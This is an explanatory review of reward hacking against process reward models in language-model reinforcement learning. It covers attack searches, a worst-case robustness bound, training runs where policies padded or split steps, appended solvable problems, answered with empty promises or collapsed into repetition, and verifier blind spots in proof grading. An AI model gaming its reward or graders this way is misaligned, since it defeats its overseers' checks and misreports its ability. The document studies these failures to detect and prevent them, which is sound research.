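### Whether the search algorithm mattered

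In a comparison on 54 GSM8K problems, MAP-Elites did no better than random edits or trying every cell with the same number of scored edits. Its average best gain per problem was 0.021, compared with 0.022 for random edits and 0.024 for trying every cell. A search that pursued only the largest gain did worst, with 0.009.

This is unsurprising, because a budget of 45 edits is more than enough to try all 25 cells. MAP-Elites might have an advantage in a space too large to search exhaustively, but the study doesn't test one. Shihab and Afrin acknowledge this and value the grid mainly as a record of which kinds of edit have worked.

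The researchers wrote all five types of edit, and the search could only choose among them, so their approach is closer to a well-organised fixed-edit test than the algorithm's name suggests.

### What covering the grid can guarantee

A PRM can still be unsafe when most of the cells in a record like this are safe. Suppose the worst exploit in each of the 25 cells gains 0.3, and a developer fixes 24 cells completely by fine-tuning the PRM on the exploits found. The average gain falls to 0.012, but the worst is still 0.3. A policy that finds the remaining cell can use it every time, so the worst case matters more than the average for training.

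Shihab and Afrin prove that, in general, the fraction of cells that have been fixed limits the average gain and the share of cells that are still bad, but puts no useful limit on the worst remaining cell. They illustrate this with an artificial grid of 576 cells, scaled so that the worst cell starts at 1. As the search gradually covered the grid, they set each cell it reached to nearly zero. The worst remaining cell was still at 0.616 when 96% of the cells were covered, and at 0.149 when only one cell was left.

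A limit on the worst case requires knowing how far any possible attack can be from one that somebody has tested. Their *metric-cover theorem* assumes some measure of distance between attacks. Let $r$ be the greatest distance from any possible attack to the nearest tested one, and suppose that the gain changes by at most $L$ for each unit of distance. If no tested attack gains more than $\varepsilon$ after the repair, then

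$$\text{worst possible gain}\;\le\;\varepsilon+Lr.$$

For instance, if $\varepsilon=0.02$, $L=0.5$ and $r=0.1$, no attack can gain more than 0.07. The bound holds because every attack lies within $r$ of a tested one, so its gain can exceed the tested attack's by at most $Lr$.

$L$ and $r$ are hard to find for real text. Shihab and Afrin applied the formula to their Qwen results, treating two edits of different types as at least 1 unit apart. The largest change in gain per unit of distance that they observed was 0.46. Testing the worst 5, 10, 15 or 20 cells gave the same limit of 0.48, which is higher than any gain they found. The limit fell to 0.02 only when they tested all 25 cells.

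The paper says that even this is not a guarantee. The true $L$ could be larger than the largest value observed. Distances are measured between cells, but two differently worded edits in the same cell may get quite different scores. A small change of wording can also change a PRM's score sharply, which would make $L$ large for any natural measure of distance. The theorem is more useful for showing what a robustness claim would require than for supporting one today.

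### How much a search predicts about training

Both searches keep most of the original solution. The gradient attack adds tokens to a flawed trace, and the grid of edits changes the ending of a correct one. A policy in training doesn't have this limit. Qwen's PRM gave a perfect score to a one-sentence promise to solve the problem. Neither search could have found that response, because the gradient attack can only add tokens to a solution and none of the edits in the grid deletes the solution.

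A test before training can still predict what a policy will do if it includes the right behaviour. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this on a task where a program can calculate the true reward exactly. The policies explained why a set of access rules had allowed or blocked a request, and the program could identify which facts had decided the outcome. The paper compared several flawed verifiers with the exact one on prepared explanations, some of them padded with irrelevant facts. One verifier checked only that the cited facts were sufficient, so it did not penalise padding, and it ranked the worse explanation higher in about a fifth of comparisons.

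The researchers then trained a 4-billion-parameter model against that verifier. The model learned to cite more facts, and its score reached 0.940 while the true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667. In ten other runs with different models and settings, training against this verifier always left the true reward lower than training against the exact verifier. The size of the gap varied, and the audit did not predict it.

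These verifiers were hand-written rules, and a learned PRM has many more ways to go wrong. But the weakness that mattered, not penalising irrelevant additions, was the same one Shihab and Afrin found. A more direct test of PRMs would let a search rewrite the entire trace and require only that the final answer be wrong or missing. The search could start from the policy's own answers, so that it would find traces the policy might plausibly write.

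## Training runs in which the policy exploits the reward model

During training, the policy can change any part of its answers, including how many steps it writes, where each step ends, and whether it attempts the problem at all. Several research groups have reported runs in which PRM scores kept rising while the answers got worse. The formula that turned step scores into a reward largely determined what the policy wrote in those runs. Answers became long and padded when the formula rewarded every extra step, and shrank to one step or none when an extra step could only lower the reward.

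### Adding steps

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, gave an early account of padding. They used PPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems. Their PRM started from the same model and learned from rollout labels. Leaving aside the KL penalty, an answer with step scores $r_1,\dots,r_n$ earned

$$5c+\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i,$$

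where $c$ is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Six steps that scored 0.9 each were therefore worth more than a right answer.

The policy's accuracy on MATH fell from 24.9% to 11.2% after one pass through the training problems, and later passes lowered it further. The same model reached 30.6% when the researchers trained it on correctness alone, and again when they added an outcome reward model's score to the correctness reward. The damage therefore came from the step scores, not from using a learned reward.

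In one example, the policy is asked for the tenth term of the sequence 1, 3, 9, 15, 25, 35. Its answer begins with the steps "Understand pattern" (scored 0.98), "Find known numbers" (0.97) and "Establish formula" (0.96), but it does none of these things. Later steps are only single words and an emoji. The total reward was 146.42. Since each step can score at most 1 and a correct answer adds only 5, the answer must have had at least 142 steps.

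The PRM did give a low score, 0.13, to a late step in this answer that consisted of the word "nothing". But because the reward was the sum of the step scores, the policy still received a small reward for it.

To confirm that the formula was at fault, Gao, Xu and colleagues lengthened correct reference solutions by hand, adding nonsense steps at the end in one version and repeating a middle step in another. Both versions received far more total reward than the original, even when the researchers subtracted a fixed penalty for each step. This check takes almost no compute, so a designer could run it before training, and it would have predicted this exploit.

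#### Splitting steps

Padding is harder to spot when the reward depends on the share of correct steps. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model with GRPO. Their PRM was *generative*: a 14-billion-parameter language model that writes an explanation and a verdict for each step, followed by a yes-or-no verdict on the whole answer. In one run, the reward was

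$$0.4\times\frac{k}{n}+0.6\times y,$$

where $k$ of the $n$ steps received the verdict "correct" and $y$ is 1 if the final verdict was yes.

Suppose the PRM rejects a 19-step solution and marks 3 of its steps incorrect. The reward is $0.4\times 16/19=0.337$. If the policy splits the correct steps until the solution has 39 steps, the reward rises to $0.4\times 36/39=0.369$. The gain is small, but GRPO can magnify it when all the answers to a problem score about the same. Splitting doesn't raise the reward if every step is marked correct.

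The number of steps rose steadily during training. One problem was to find the sum of the bases in which 17 divides 97. The policy solved it in 19 steps at training step 80 and in 39 steps at training step 270. Both solutions reach the right answer, 70, but the longer one opens with a remark about the need to understand the notation. It also includes 14 in a list of divisors that should all exceed 16, then discards it two steps later. Of the four reward formulas that Rahman and colleagues compared using the same PRM, the one used in this run gave the lowest test accuracy.

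Step counts grew even more under another of their formulas, *selective advantage*, which is meant to avoid penalizing good steps for a bad result. It reinforces only the steps marked correct in answers that score above the group average, and penalizes only the steps marked incorrect in answers that score below it. The PRM judged very long answers poorly and marked few of their steps incorrect. Long successful answers therefore kept nearly all their reinforcement and, by the same formula, long failed answers avoided most of their penalty.

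#### Padding in other kinds of training

Policies trained on tasks other than mathematics can also exploit their reward. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, trained language models as judges that compare two answers, write a critique and pick the better answer. Part of the reward depended on how well the critique matched one written by a person. They first measured this by recall, the share of the person's points that the model also made. Making more points can't lower recall, so the policy learned to make too many. Benchmark results fell even as the training reward rose.

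They then switched to F1, which also accounts for the share of the model's own points that match the person's. In long runs, the policy began repeating identical critiques. Its answers became very long, and the process reward rose while the reward for picking the better answer fell. If a critique makes one good point and three bad ones, a quarter of its points match. Repeating the good point four more times raises that to five-eighths if each repeat is counted. The researchers therefore told the language model that compared the critiques to check for repeated arguments first. They describe both exploits but don't report how large the effects were.

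Policies can pad their reasoning even when the reward isn't learned. *Monitorable Chart Reasoning Agents via Verifiable Process Rewards* (2026) trained policies to answer questions about charts, using hand-written rules that rewarded long reasoning, among other things. Some policies made their reasoning longer by adding blank lines or repeating the same step.

A policy can also exploit a process reward model when the scores are not added up across turns. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter agent to edit film trailers, a task that takes dozens of turns with software tools. A commercial model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored each turn. The training algorithm compared each score with the scores of other attempts at the same turn and used the result to adjust the credit for that turn only, so later turns did not affect the adjustment.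 Every turn also shared in the credit for the finished edit.

Even so, the agent began to reason at excessive length and make redundant tool calls. Its turn scores kept rising while it completed fewer tasks and its outcome scores fell. On three of the four types of task, it scored lower than an agent trained on outcomes alone. On the longest type, it scored 0.239 against the other agent's 0.201, so the turn scores carried some useful information.

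Each turn was credited only with its own score, which is the condition that Uesato and colleagues' argument about tampering relies on. But this condition does not prevent the agent from earning reward for a turn that looks diligent on its own, such as inspecting a clip it has already inspected.

### Appending a problem that the policy can solve

In their first runs, Rahman and colleagues used only the final yes-or-no verdict as the reward and did not restrict the answer's format. The reward reached its maximum of 1.0 within 50 to 100 training steps, but accuracy on MATH-500 and the AIME competitions fell to nearly zero.

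The policy had learned to attempt the assigned problem and then add a different one that it could solve. In the published example, the problem was to find how many minutes a walk takes, including a stop at a coffee shop. The policy answered 2.5 instead of the correct 204. It then added a second problem, multiplying a two-entry matrix by $-\tfrac12$, solved it correctly, and repeated the exercise. The PRM gave a score of 1.0, apparently because it was now judging the matrix problem.

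Tests that swap the question above a finished solution had already suggested that a PRM's scores depend only weakly on whether the solution matches the question. This finding is relevant to training even though a policy can't edit its prompt, because the policy can append a problem of its own to its response.

The paper's results don't fully support its abstract, which describes the exploits as unique to training with generative PRMs. A verifier that judged only the whole answer, not its individual steps, also failed in this experiment. Its run looked healthy until about training step 400, then suddenly collapsed. The step-by-step verifiers failed much sooner, but with so few runs, the difference in timing could be due to chance.

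The researchers solved the problem by giving no reward unless an answer had exactly one answer field, one boxed result and nothing afterwards. With these rules, training on the same verdicts improved accuracy. The rules are effective because a program can enforce them without judgement, but they block only the exploit that the researchers had already seen.

### Planning without solving

Policies can also raise their scores by leaving out the parts of a solution that are likely to go wrong. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) describe three versions of this that they found while developing a training method called PURE. They trained Qwen models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on about 8,000 problems from MATH. They trained their PRM, which also has 7 billion parameters, on the human labels in PRM800K. Its scores can be negative, so a bad step can receive a penalty instead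 of just a small reward.

When the reward was the sum of the step scores, the policy learned to plan without calculating anything. For example, one trigonometry problem was to evaluate 1/cos²10° + 1/sin²20° + 1/sin²40°, which equals 12. The policy wrote seven steps with headings. It recommended rewriting the terms with identities, combining the constants and, in the last step, adding everything up "to arrive at the final numerical value", but no number appears in the solution.

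Another of the paper's examples, an attempt to rotate a complex number around a point, shows how training produces this. The attempt has three planning steps followed by six solution steps. With sum-based credit, each step's credit is its own score plus the scores of all later steps. The table leaves out the comparison with other answers and the KL penalty.

| Step | Type | Step score | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
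| 1 | Planning | 0.97 | 2.54 |
| 2 | Planning | 0.75 | 1.57 |
| 3 | Planning | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| 4 | Solution | 0.90 | −0.17 |
| 5 | Solution | −0.53 | −1.07 |
| 6 | Solution | 0.70 | −0.54 |
| 7 | Solution | −0.70 | −1.24 |
| 8 | Solution | −0.22 | −0.54 |
| 9 | Solution | −0.32 | −0.32 |

Training makes steps with positive credit more likely and steps with negative credit less likely. Here it encourages every planning step and discourages every solution step, including two that the PRM had scored at 0.90 and 0.70. The policy would have earned slightly more by stopping after the plan, with a total of 2.71 instead of 2.54.

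A fully correct solution would have scored higher than both, since every correct step adds to the total. So the incentive to stop at the plan is strongest on problems the policy usually gets wrong, which are also the ones it has the most to learn from.

The runs with sum-based credit collapsed at about training step 25. By step 80, average accuracy on five benchmarks had dropped to around 30%, compared with 39.5% for the starting model. Rewarding correct final answers on a tenth of the problems did not prevent the collapse, just as the correctness reward had not protected the policy that Gao, Xu and colleagues trained. That policy's answer opened with the same kind of plan ("Understand pattern", "Find known numbers"). The main difference is that meaningless steps followed the plan, because a PRM whose scores never go below zero rewards those steps too.

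### Putting everything in one step

A PRM can score steps separately only if the boundaries between them are marked, and the policy controls the marking. Cheng and colleagues split answers into steps at blank lines. In one variant of their method, the policy stopped writing blank lines, so the PRM received each solution as a single long step.

In the paper's example, a triangle has two sides of 34 and a base of 32. The policy places it on a grid as if it had a right angle, which it doesn't, and calculates the median to the base as $\sqrt{545}$ instead of 30. The reasoning goes wrong at a definite point, which a PRM is meant to locate, but here the PRM could give only one score for the whole text.

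Rahman and colleagues saw the same thing with a reward formula from earlier work. Their policy marked steps with tags and learned to put the entire solution inside one pair of tags.

Both formulas subtract an average step reward from each step's reward and then add up the differences. Suppose the average step reward is 0.1, and a one-step answer and a ten-step answer each receive a total reward of 1. The one-step answer scores $1-0.1=0.9$, and the ten-step answer scores $1-10\times 0.1=0$. Each additional step lowers the score by 0.1, so the shorter answer scores higher even though both received the same total reward.

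Cheng and colleagues identified this bias and removed it by calculating the average differently. Rahman and colleagues instead attribute it to their reward formula, which divides the reward for each step by the number of steps, so a single correct step earns 1 and each of ten correct steps earns 0.1. That can't be the whole explanation, because the ten steps still add up to 1. Rahman and colleagues also mention a second cause that may matter more. Given one very long step, the PRM tended to split it up again and mark the first part correct, which earned the policy credit for the whole step.

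This exploit comes from an arithmetic error in the training formula, so it is weak evidence about the quality of the PRM. The error turns the PRM into an outcome reward model until someone notices it, after which it is relatively easy to fix.

### Stopping before the solution begins

Cheng and colleagues based credit on the lowest step score instead of the sum, which kept training stable for much longer. But whenever the PRM was the only source of reward, the policy eventually began to answer mathematics problems with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing at all. Such answers avoid mistakes because they contain nothing that could be wrong. In the run that they plot, this happened at training step 270, after accuracy had improved substantially.

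Tiwari and colleagues trained a policy against Qwen's 7-billion-parameter PRM and got nearly the same result. The policy was a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, trained with GRPO on AIME 2024 problems, and its reward was the minimum step score. Within 100 training steps, the reward had reached 1.0 and accuracy had dropped to zero. The policy's answer to every problem was "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

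PRMs accept such answers because a step's score doesn't depend on what comes after it. A sentence that promises to solve the problem is a valid opening, and it gets the same score whether a complete proof follows it or nothing does. The error is stopping there, which the PRM doesn't score.

The minimum makes this the best possible strategy. For any solution with step scores $r_1,\dots,r_n$,

$$\min(r_1,\dots,r_n)\le r_1,$$

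so no solution can score higher than its own first step would have scored alone. This is true even of a PRM that never misjudges a step. Such a PRM would give the empty promise a perfect score, and a flawless solution could only equal it, while a solution with one slip would score lower. The policy is responding to a badly posed question, namely whether any step is wrong, when the designer wanted to know whether the problem had been solved.

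"Happy Birthday" is a slightly different case, because a PRM could reasonably give it a low score for being irrelevant. But it contains no mathematical error either, and the PRM would have had little training in rejecting irrelevant text, because the solutions in PRM800K are all attempts at problems.

A value model should be less open to this exploit, because on a hard problem the chance of reaching the right answer is still low after an empty promise. Skywork's PRM, the other one that Tiwari and colleagues trained against, is a value model, and the policy trained against it kept writing full solutions.

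A policy that has collapsed in this way is unlikely to recover on its own. If all the answers to a question are the same sentence and all score 1.0, their GRPO advantages are zero, so only a KL penalty, if the run uses one, can move the policy back. *Monitorable Chart Reasoning Agents via Verifiable Process Rewards* also describes policies that collapsed early in training and never recovered.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that reward hacking is inevitable when a PRM of this kind is the only reward. Results from *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) support this conclusion but don't prove it. Policies quickly exploited a PRM trained on the same human labels. They also exploited a PRM trained without any labels, though less often and less severely.

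Cheng and colleagues suggest that generative PRMs might solve the problem by making better use of language models' abilities. Experiments by Rahman and colleagues offer some support. Their generative PRM gave its final verdict after processing the whole response, and they do not list empty answers among the exploits, even for the runs without format rules. The exploit in those runs was the appended matrix problem.

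### How much of the gain is style

Tiwari and colleagues trained a policy against Skywork's 1.5-billion-parameter PRM. The policy's reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8. Its answers were elaborate, but its accuracy never exceeded 3% to 4%. The researchers wanted to know whether the PRM was responding to better reasoning that happened to end in wrong answers, or just to a style of writing that it scored highly.

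They had the trained policy answer problems from AIME 2025, which it had not seen in training, and then rephrased its answers while keeping the mathematics the same. A score that reflects the reasoning should survive this, while a score that reflects the wording should not. The PRM gave these mean scores:

| Answers | Mean PRM score |
|---|---|
| Policy before training | 0.246 |
| Policy after training, rephrased | 0.472 |
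| Policy after training | 0.641 |

Training had raised the score from 0.246 to 0.641. Rephrasing lowered it to 0.472, removing 43% of the gain. Tiwari and colleagues attribute that 43% to style and the remaining 57% to content.

The same kind of edit had a much smaller effect in the fixed-edit test, where rephrasing ordinary solutions lowered the score from Skywork's PRM by an average of 0.02. That test used the 7-billion-parameter version, which may account for some of the difference. But one would also expect a larger effect after training, because training selects wording that the PRM overrates. If training does contribute, a PRM's stability on ordinary text is poor evidence that it will be stable on text from a policy trained against it.

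The 43% figure is uncertain because the experiment did not also rephrase the policy's answers from before training as a control. Rephrasing replaces the policy's style with the rephrasing model's, which may also affect the PRM's score. If rephrasing raised the original score from 0.246 to 0.30, for example, the trained policy's advantage in content would be 0.17 instead of 0.23. If rephrasing lowered the original score, the advantage would be larger.

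The bigger risk is misreading the other 57% of the gain, which remained after rephrasing, as better reasoning. Nobody has shown that it is. Rephrasing doesn't change the number of steps, their order or their claims. If the policy had learned to add a round of checks, or to finish with the kind of step that the PRM scores highly, the benefit would survive rephrasing and count as content. So would the benefit from all the padding exploits described above. With accuracy near zero, there is no particular reason to think that the reasoning improved at all. Having experts mark the steps before and after training would settle whether it did.

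The training set-up also limits what the run can show. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so an accuracy of 3% means solving about one. The policy was a small general-purpose model that could solve almost none of them, so it produced hardly any correct solutions for the reward to reinforce. This made it almost certain that scores would rise while accuracy stayed flat. The run shows that Skywork's PRM gives high scores to some wrong answers and that ordinary training can lead a policy to produce them, but not how training with the same PRM would affect a policy that already solves half its problems.

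The policies in the other mathematics experiments could solve many of their test problems from the start. Gao, Xu and colleagues began with a model that solved a quarter of the MATH problems, and one of Cheng and colleagues' policies started at 71.8% on MATH-500. Both groups still saw severe exploits, so the evidence that PRMs are vulnerable in training doesn't depend on the AIME runs.

### A collapse within five gradient steps

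Cheng and colleagues describe one failure that happened despite answer checking, and perhaps partly because of it. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on PRM scores at twice the usual weight, plus a reward for correct final answers on a tenth of the problems. The run went well for the first 360 steps.

They tracked how repetitive the answers were, measured by how much text recurs within an answer, and how many answers reached the limit of 8,192 tokens. Up to step 360, the only long and repetitive answers were wrong ones, and they did no harm. At step 361, the checker marked highly repetitive answers correct for the first time. By step 365, reward and accuracy had dropped sharply. The run updated the policy's weights once per step, so the collapse took about five updates.

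Cheng and colleagues attribute the repetition to both the checker and the PRM. The checker scores only the final answer, so it rewards a repetitive solution as long as the answer is right. After a few such rewards, training reinforces repetition itself. The PRM should have given these solutions low scores, but its training data contained no endless repetition, and it did not penalize them.

The sequence of events fits this explanation, but it comes from a single run, and their attempt to test the explanation was inconclusive. They changed the reward so that correct but highly repetitive answers earned 0 instead of 1, but this barely helped. They say the policy switched to repeating itself in near-synonyms, which their measure of repetition could not detect.

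It is also possible that the checker was not the main cause of the collapse. Each update used 512 answers, 8 to each of 64 problems. Only about a tenth of the problems had a known answer to check against, so on average roughly 50 answers per update could earn the correctness reward. All 512 received PRM scores, which had double weight. If the PRM scored repetitive answers well, it could have caused the collapse largely on its own, which would also explain why withholding the correctness reward made so little difference. Repeating the run with the PRM's weight set to zero from step 355 onwards would help distinguish these explanations.

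### Warning signs

The clearest sign of exploitation in all these runs is that the reward rises while accuracy, measured against known answers, stalls or falls. Detecting it requires some problems with known answers, even if those answers are not used in the reward. Cheng and colleagues recorded accuracy during their runs with PRM scores alone, which let them date the exploit to step 270.

Accuracy can fall well before anything else looks wrong. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of reinforcement learning on language models, describes a run whose reward was based on the model's behaviour, not a PRM. By step 1,000, the reward was about 0.50, but the share of exactly correct answers on held-out questions had fallen from 26.8% to 19.9%. Then, at step 1,302, the answers suddenly became so long that they hit the length limit. The team thought the limit was the cause and doubled it,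 but the collapse happened again at step 1,416.

The other common sign is a sudden change in length or in the number of steps. Padding increases both. Putting everything in one step cuts the step count to one but may leave the length unchanged, and an empty promise reduces both to almost nothing. The two are therefore worth tracking separately, along with average step length, which would have exposed the single-word and emoji steps in the padded answers. Length alone is ambiguous because backtracking and checking one's work also make answers longer. Cheng and colleagues point out that such habits earn high scores too, and can improve reasoning.

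Averages over all answers can hide important changes. In the run that collapsed within five updates, repetition was already common among wrong answers when it began to appear among right ones. A researcher watching the curves would have had only minutes or hours to react, so an automatic stop would be more useful than a chart. It also helps to save copies of the policy during training. Cheng and colleagues saved one every 50 steps, and they report benchmark results for the best copy rather than the final policy.

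A short trial run without exploitation is weak evidence that a longer run will avoid it, because the exploits described above began anywhere from step 25 to step 400. When Gao, Xu and colleagues standardised the step scores before adding them up, accuracy on MATH was 29.7% after the second pass through the data, almost as good as training on correctness alone, but it had fallen to 12.4% after the fifth.

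Reward and accuracy curves also don't show how a policy earns its reward. A reward of 1.0 with accuracy near zero looks much the same whether the policy is appending a matrix problem or promising to solve the problem step by step. The researchers found out which by reading the answers.

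## What developers of large reasoning models report

In most runs where researchers saw a policy exploit a PRM, the policy had 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. Companies train far larger models, and some describe the rewards they used. These reports provide less controlled evidence than the experiments, because a company rarely repeats an expensive run just to compare rewards. But they show which rewards developers kept at full scale, and in one case why a company gave up on PRMs.

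### Why DeepSeek gave up on process reward models

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. An appendix to the revised paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), lists PRMs among the team's unsuccessful attempts and gives three reasons.

One problem is that steps are hard to define in general reasoning. DeepSeek's own R1-Zero, which was trained by reinforcement learning alone, illustrates this. During its training, words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as frequent. If a trace includes a wrong turn and then a recovery, the wrong turn could count as a bad step or as useful exploration. Uesato and colleagues' labelling rule would count even the recovery as incorrect.

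Another reason is that steps are hard to judge, since automatic labels may not be good enough and human labelling doesn't scale. The last and strongest claim is that once developers introduce a model-based PRM, "it inevitably leads to reward hacking", and that retraining the PRM takes extra compute and complicates the whole process.

The appendix has no experiment to support the word "inevitably". It cites the scaling laws of Gao, Schulman and Hilton, which concern outcome reward models. Guo and colleagues refer to their own experiments with PRMs but don't give the PRM's size, the source of its labels, the formula that turned step scores into a reward, or any results. The missing formula matters most, because if DeepSeek added up the step scores, that may have caused the failure, as it did in some of the smaller runs.

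The paper does plot one case of reward hacking, but it involves an outcome reward model, not a process reward model. DeepSeek trained this model to reward helpfulness, using 66,000 pairs of answers to non-reasoning questions. As the policy's helpfulness reward rose, its performance on Codeforces programming problems fell. DeepSeek therefore used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of R1's final training stage.

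Guo and colleagues found PRMs good at ranking finished answers and guiding search, but thought they helped too little in large-scale reinforcement learning to justify the extra compute. That could be true even if someone found a way to prevent reward hacking. They also caution that their failure with PRMs doesn't mean PRMs can't produce effective reasoning models.

For reasoning tasks, DeepSeek used verifiable rewards instead. R1-Zero's reward gave equal weight to a correct answer and a correct format. Over 10,400 training steps, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. So a model can become very good at competition mathematics without scores for individual reasoning steps, though the run doesn't show whether such scores would have helped or hurt.

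DeepSeek still accepts some learned judges. Guo and colleagues also consider it robust to have a language model compare a short answer with a reference answer, which is much easier than judging a step without a reference.

### A reward model that cannot outvote the answer

A few months earlier, Alibaba's Qwen team had combined a learned reward with answer checking. The reward model was an outcome reward model, trained on whether final answers were correct, although the *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (2024) describes it as a source of more detailed feedback on intermediate steps. The Qwen2.5-Math-PRMs that researchers later attacked are different models.

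If the reward model's score is $r_m$, and $r_v$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the policy earned

$$r=\sigma(0.5\,r_m)+(r_v-1),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Right answers therefore earn between 0 and 1, and wrong answers between −1 and 0. A wrong answer with a score of 4 earns −0.12, while a right answer with a score of −4 earns 0.12. In the run by Gao, Xu and colleagues, by contrast, the learned scores could outweigh correctness.

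The policy could still exploit the reward model when all 32 sampled answers to a question were right or all were wrong, because the learned score alone then determined which answers training reinforced. This would have been rare at first, because the Qwen team kept only problems that earlier models had solved in 2 to 5 of 8 attempts, but it becomes more common as the policy improves. If the policy solves a problem 95% of the time, all 32 answers are right in about a fifth of cases. The harm in those cases is limited, because the reward model is only ranking right answers. The report doesn't mention any exploitation in its account of this training stage.

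### Learned verifiers for proofs

Answer checking doesn't work for proofs, because the reasoning is the whole task. Ten months after releasing R1, DeepSeek did train a model against a learned judge. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model as a verifier that lists the problems in a proof and then scores the whole proof 0, 0.5 or 1. The verifier is not a PRM, because it doesn't score individual steps, but there is the same danger that a policy will find wrong proofs that the verifier accepts.

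Shao and colleagues first rewarded the verifier for matching the scores that mathematicians had given to sample proofs, so it could earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score while inventing the problems it reported. They then trained a second model, the *meta-verifier*, to check whether the reported problems existed and justified the score, and multiplied its rating into the verifier's reward. The meta-verifier's average quality rating for the verifier's critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the proof scores. Because the verifier was trained to earn high ratings from the same model, part of the rise could reflect critiques that suit the meta-verifier without being better.

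The generator, the model that wrote the proofs, also had to assess them. Its reward weighted the verifier's score for the proof at 0.76 and the quality of the self-assessment at 0.24.

| | Generator claims the proof is correct | Generator reports a fatal flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier gives 1 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| Verifier gives 0 | 0.00 | 0.24 |

If these are the only outcomes, claiming success raises the expected reward only when the verifier is more likely than not to accept the proof. This discourages unfounded claims of success. But the reward measures honesty by the verifier's judgment, not by whether the proof is correct, so a generator that reports a real error the verifier missed loses 0.24.

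Shao and colleagues guarded against such blind spots mainly by continuing to retrain the verifier, a need that Guo and colleagues had counted as a drawback of PRMs. As the generator improved, they ran the verifier many times on the generator's new proofs, used meta-verification to confirm the problems the verifier reported, and added the resulting labels to its training data. In the last two rounds, this process replaced human labelling entirely. They report that the automatic labels agreed well with experts' judgements, but give no figure.

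The developers don't describe the generator exploiting the verifier. Some of their tests couldn't have detected this because their own final verifier did the grading. One such test compared their system with models from OpenAI and Google, which had never trained against that verifier. The human grading is better evidence. Mathematicians judged that the system fully solved 20 of 24 problems from three competitions, including five of the six at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Each solution came from a search that ran up to 64 verifier checks per proof, so the result doesn't show how often a single high-scoring proof was wrong.

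### A blind spot shared by several graders

Nvidia trained a 550-billion-parameter model with nearly the same reward, keeping the score for the proof but dropping the self-assessment (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026, *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*). During training, the team had OpenAI's GPT-5.5 grade the policy's proofs on 133 separate problems, and these grades rose along with the reward. This is a useful check because a policy exploiting quirks of the training judge would probably get lower grades from a different model.

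However, it can't detect errors that both models make. The finished system, which combined three versions of the model, entered the 2026 IMO and earned 30 of 42 points, one more than it needed for a gold medal. Its own verifiers had estimated about 32 points, as had a separate jury of models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In both estimates, all the excess points came from the two problems the system had failed to solve. Moshkov and colleagues call this a "shared blind spot".

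They also tested the verifiers on 300 proofs from practice problems, treating the jury's grades as correct. The test covered the checks used during search, not the training reward. The verifiers accepted 1.1% of the incorrect proofs when all 16 judgements had to be favourable, and 17.0% when 14 were enough. The stricter rule also rejected 81.3% of the correct proofs.

Even unanimous approval didn't rule out serious errors. The jury gave one accepted proof zero because an explicit counterexample refuted its result, yet all 24 judgements from the three versions of Nvidia's model had given it full marks. More votes from related models would not have helped. A search might come across such a proof once, but a policy in training could learn to write more proofs like it.

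### Code, chat and agents

Nvidia's smaller Nemotron-Cascade 2 has 30 billion parameters, of which it uses 3 billion at a time. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, trained it in stages with different rewards, including these:

| Task | Source of the reward | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | Checks of measurable limits, such as a word count | No reward for answers that hit the length limit |
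| Chat | A language model that compares pairs of answers | Length adjustment, KL penalty, about 30 steps |
| Competitive programming | Test suites | Strict pass-or-fail reward |
| Code repair without a way to run the code | A 120-billion-parameter language model | Removal of easy problems |

The developers chose a pass-or-fail reward for programming "to avoid potential reward hacking", so the policy gets no partial credit for a program that passes most but not all tests. For code repair, the judge scored the whole repair, and the share of problems solved on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, rose from 41.9% to 44.3%. Removing easy problems makes training more efficient but doesn't protect the judge from exploitation.

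Yang and colleagues also found a way to give every token its own feedback without a PRM. In *on-policy distillation*, the policy writes an answer, and a teacher model shows how likely it would have been to write each token. The feedback for token $y_t$ after the text $s_t$ is

$$a_t=\log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t\mid s_t)-\log \pi_{\text{policy}}(y_t\mid s_t).$$

The reward for a token is positive when the teacher would have been more likely than the policy to write it. Its average over the tokens the policy might write next can't exceed zero, and reaches zero when the two models agree. The policy therefore can't accumulate reward by padding, as it can with a sum of step scores. But this feedback only pulls the policy towards the teacher, so any progress beyond the teacher has to come from elsewhere.

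Accuracy on the AIME 2025 mathematics problems rose from 89.9% to 92.0% within 30 steps of distillation and to 91.0% after 25 steps of GRPO. The one-point difference is too small to show which method is better.

For tasks such as writing and conversation, developers increasingly use *rubrics*, lists of criteria that a model grader checks. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) finds rubric-like criteria in the training or data pipelines of the Chinese models Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4. DeepSeek-V4's developers also report using a generative reward model for tasks that are hard to verify.

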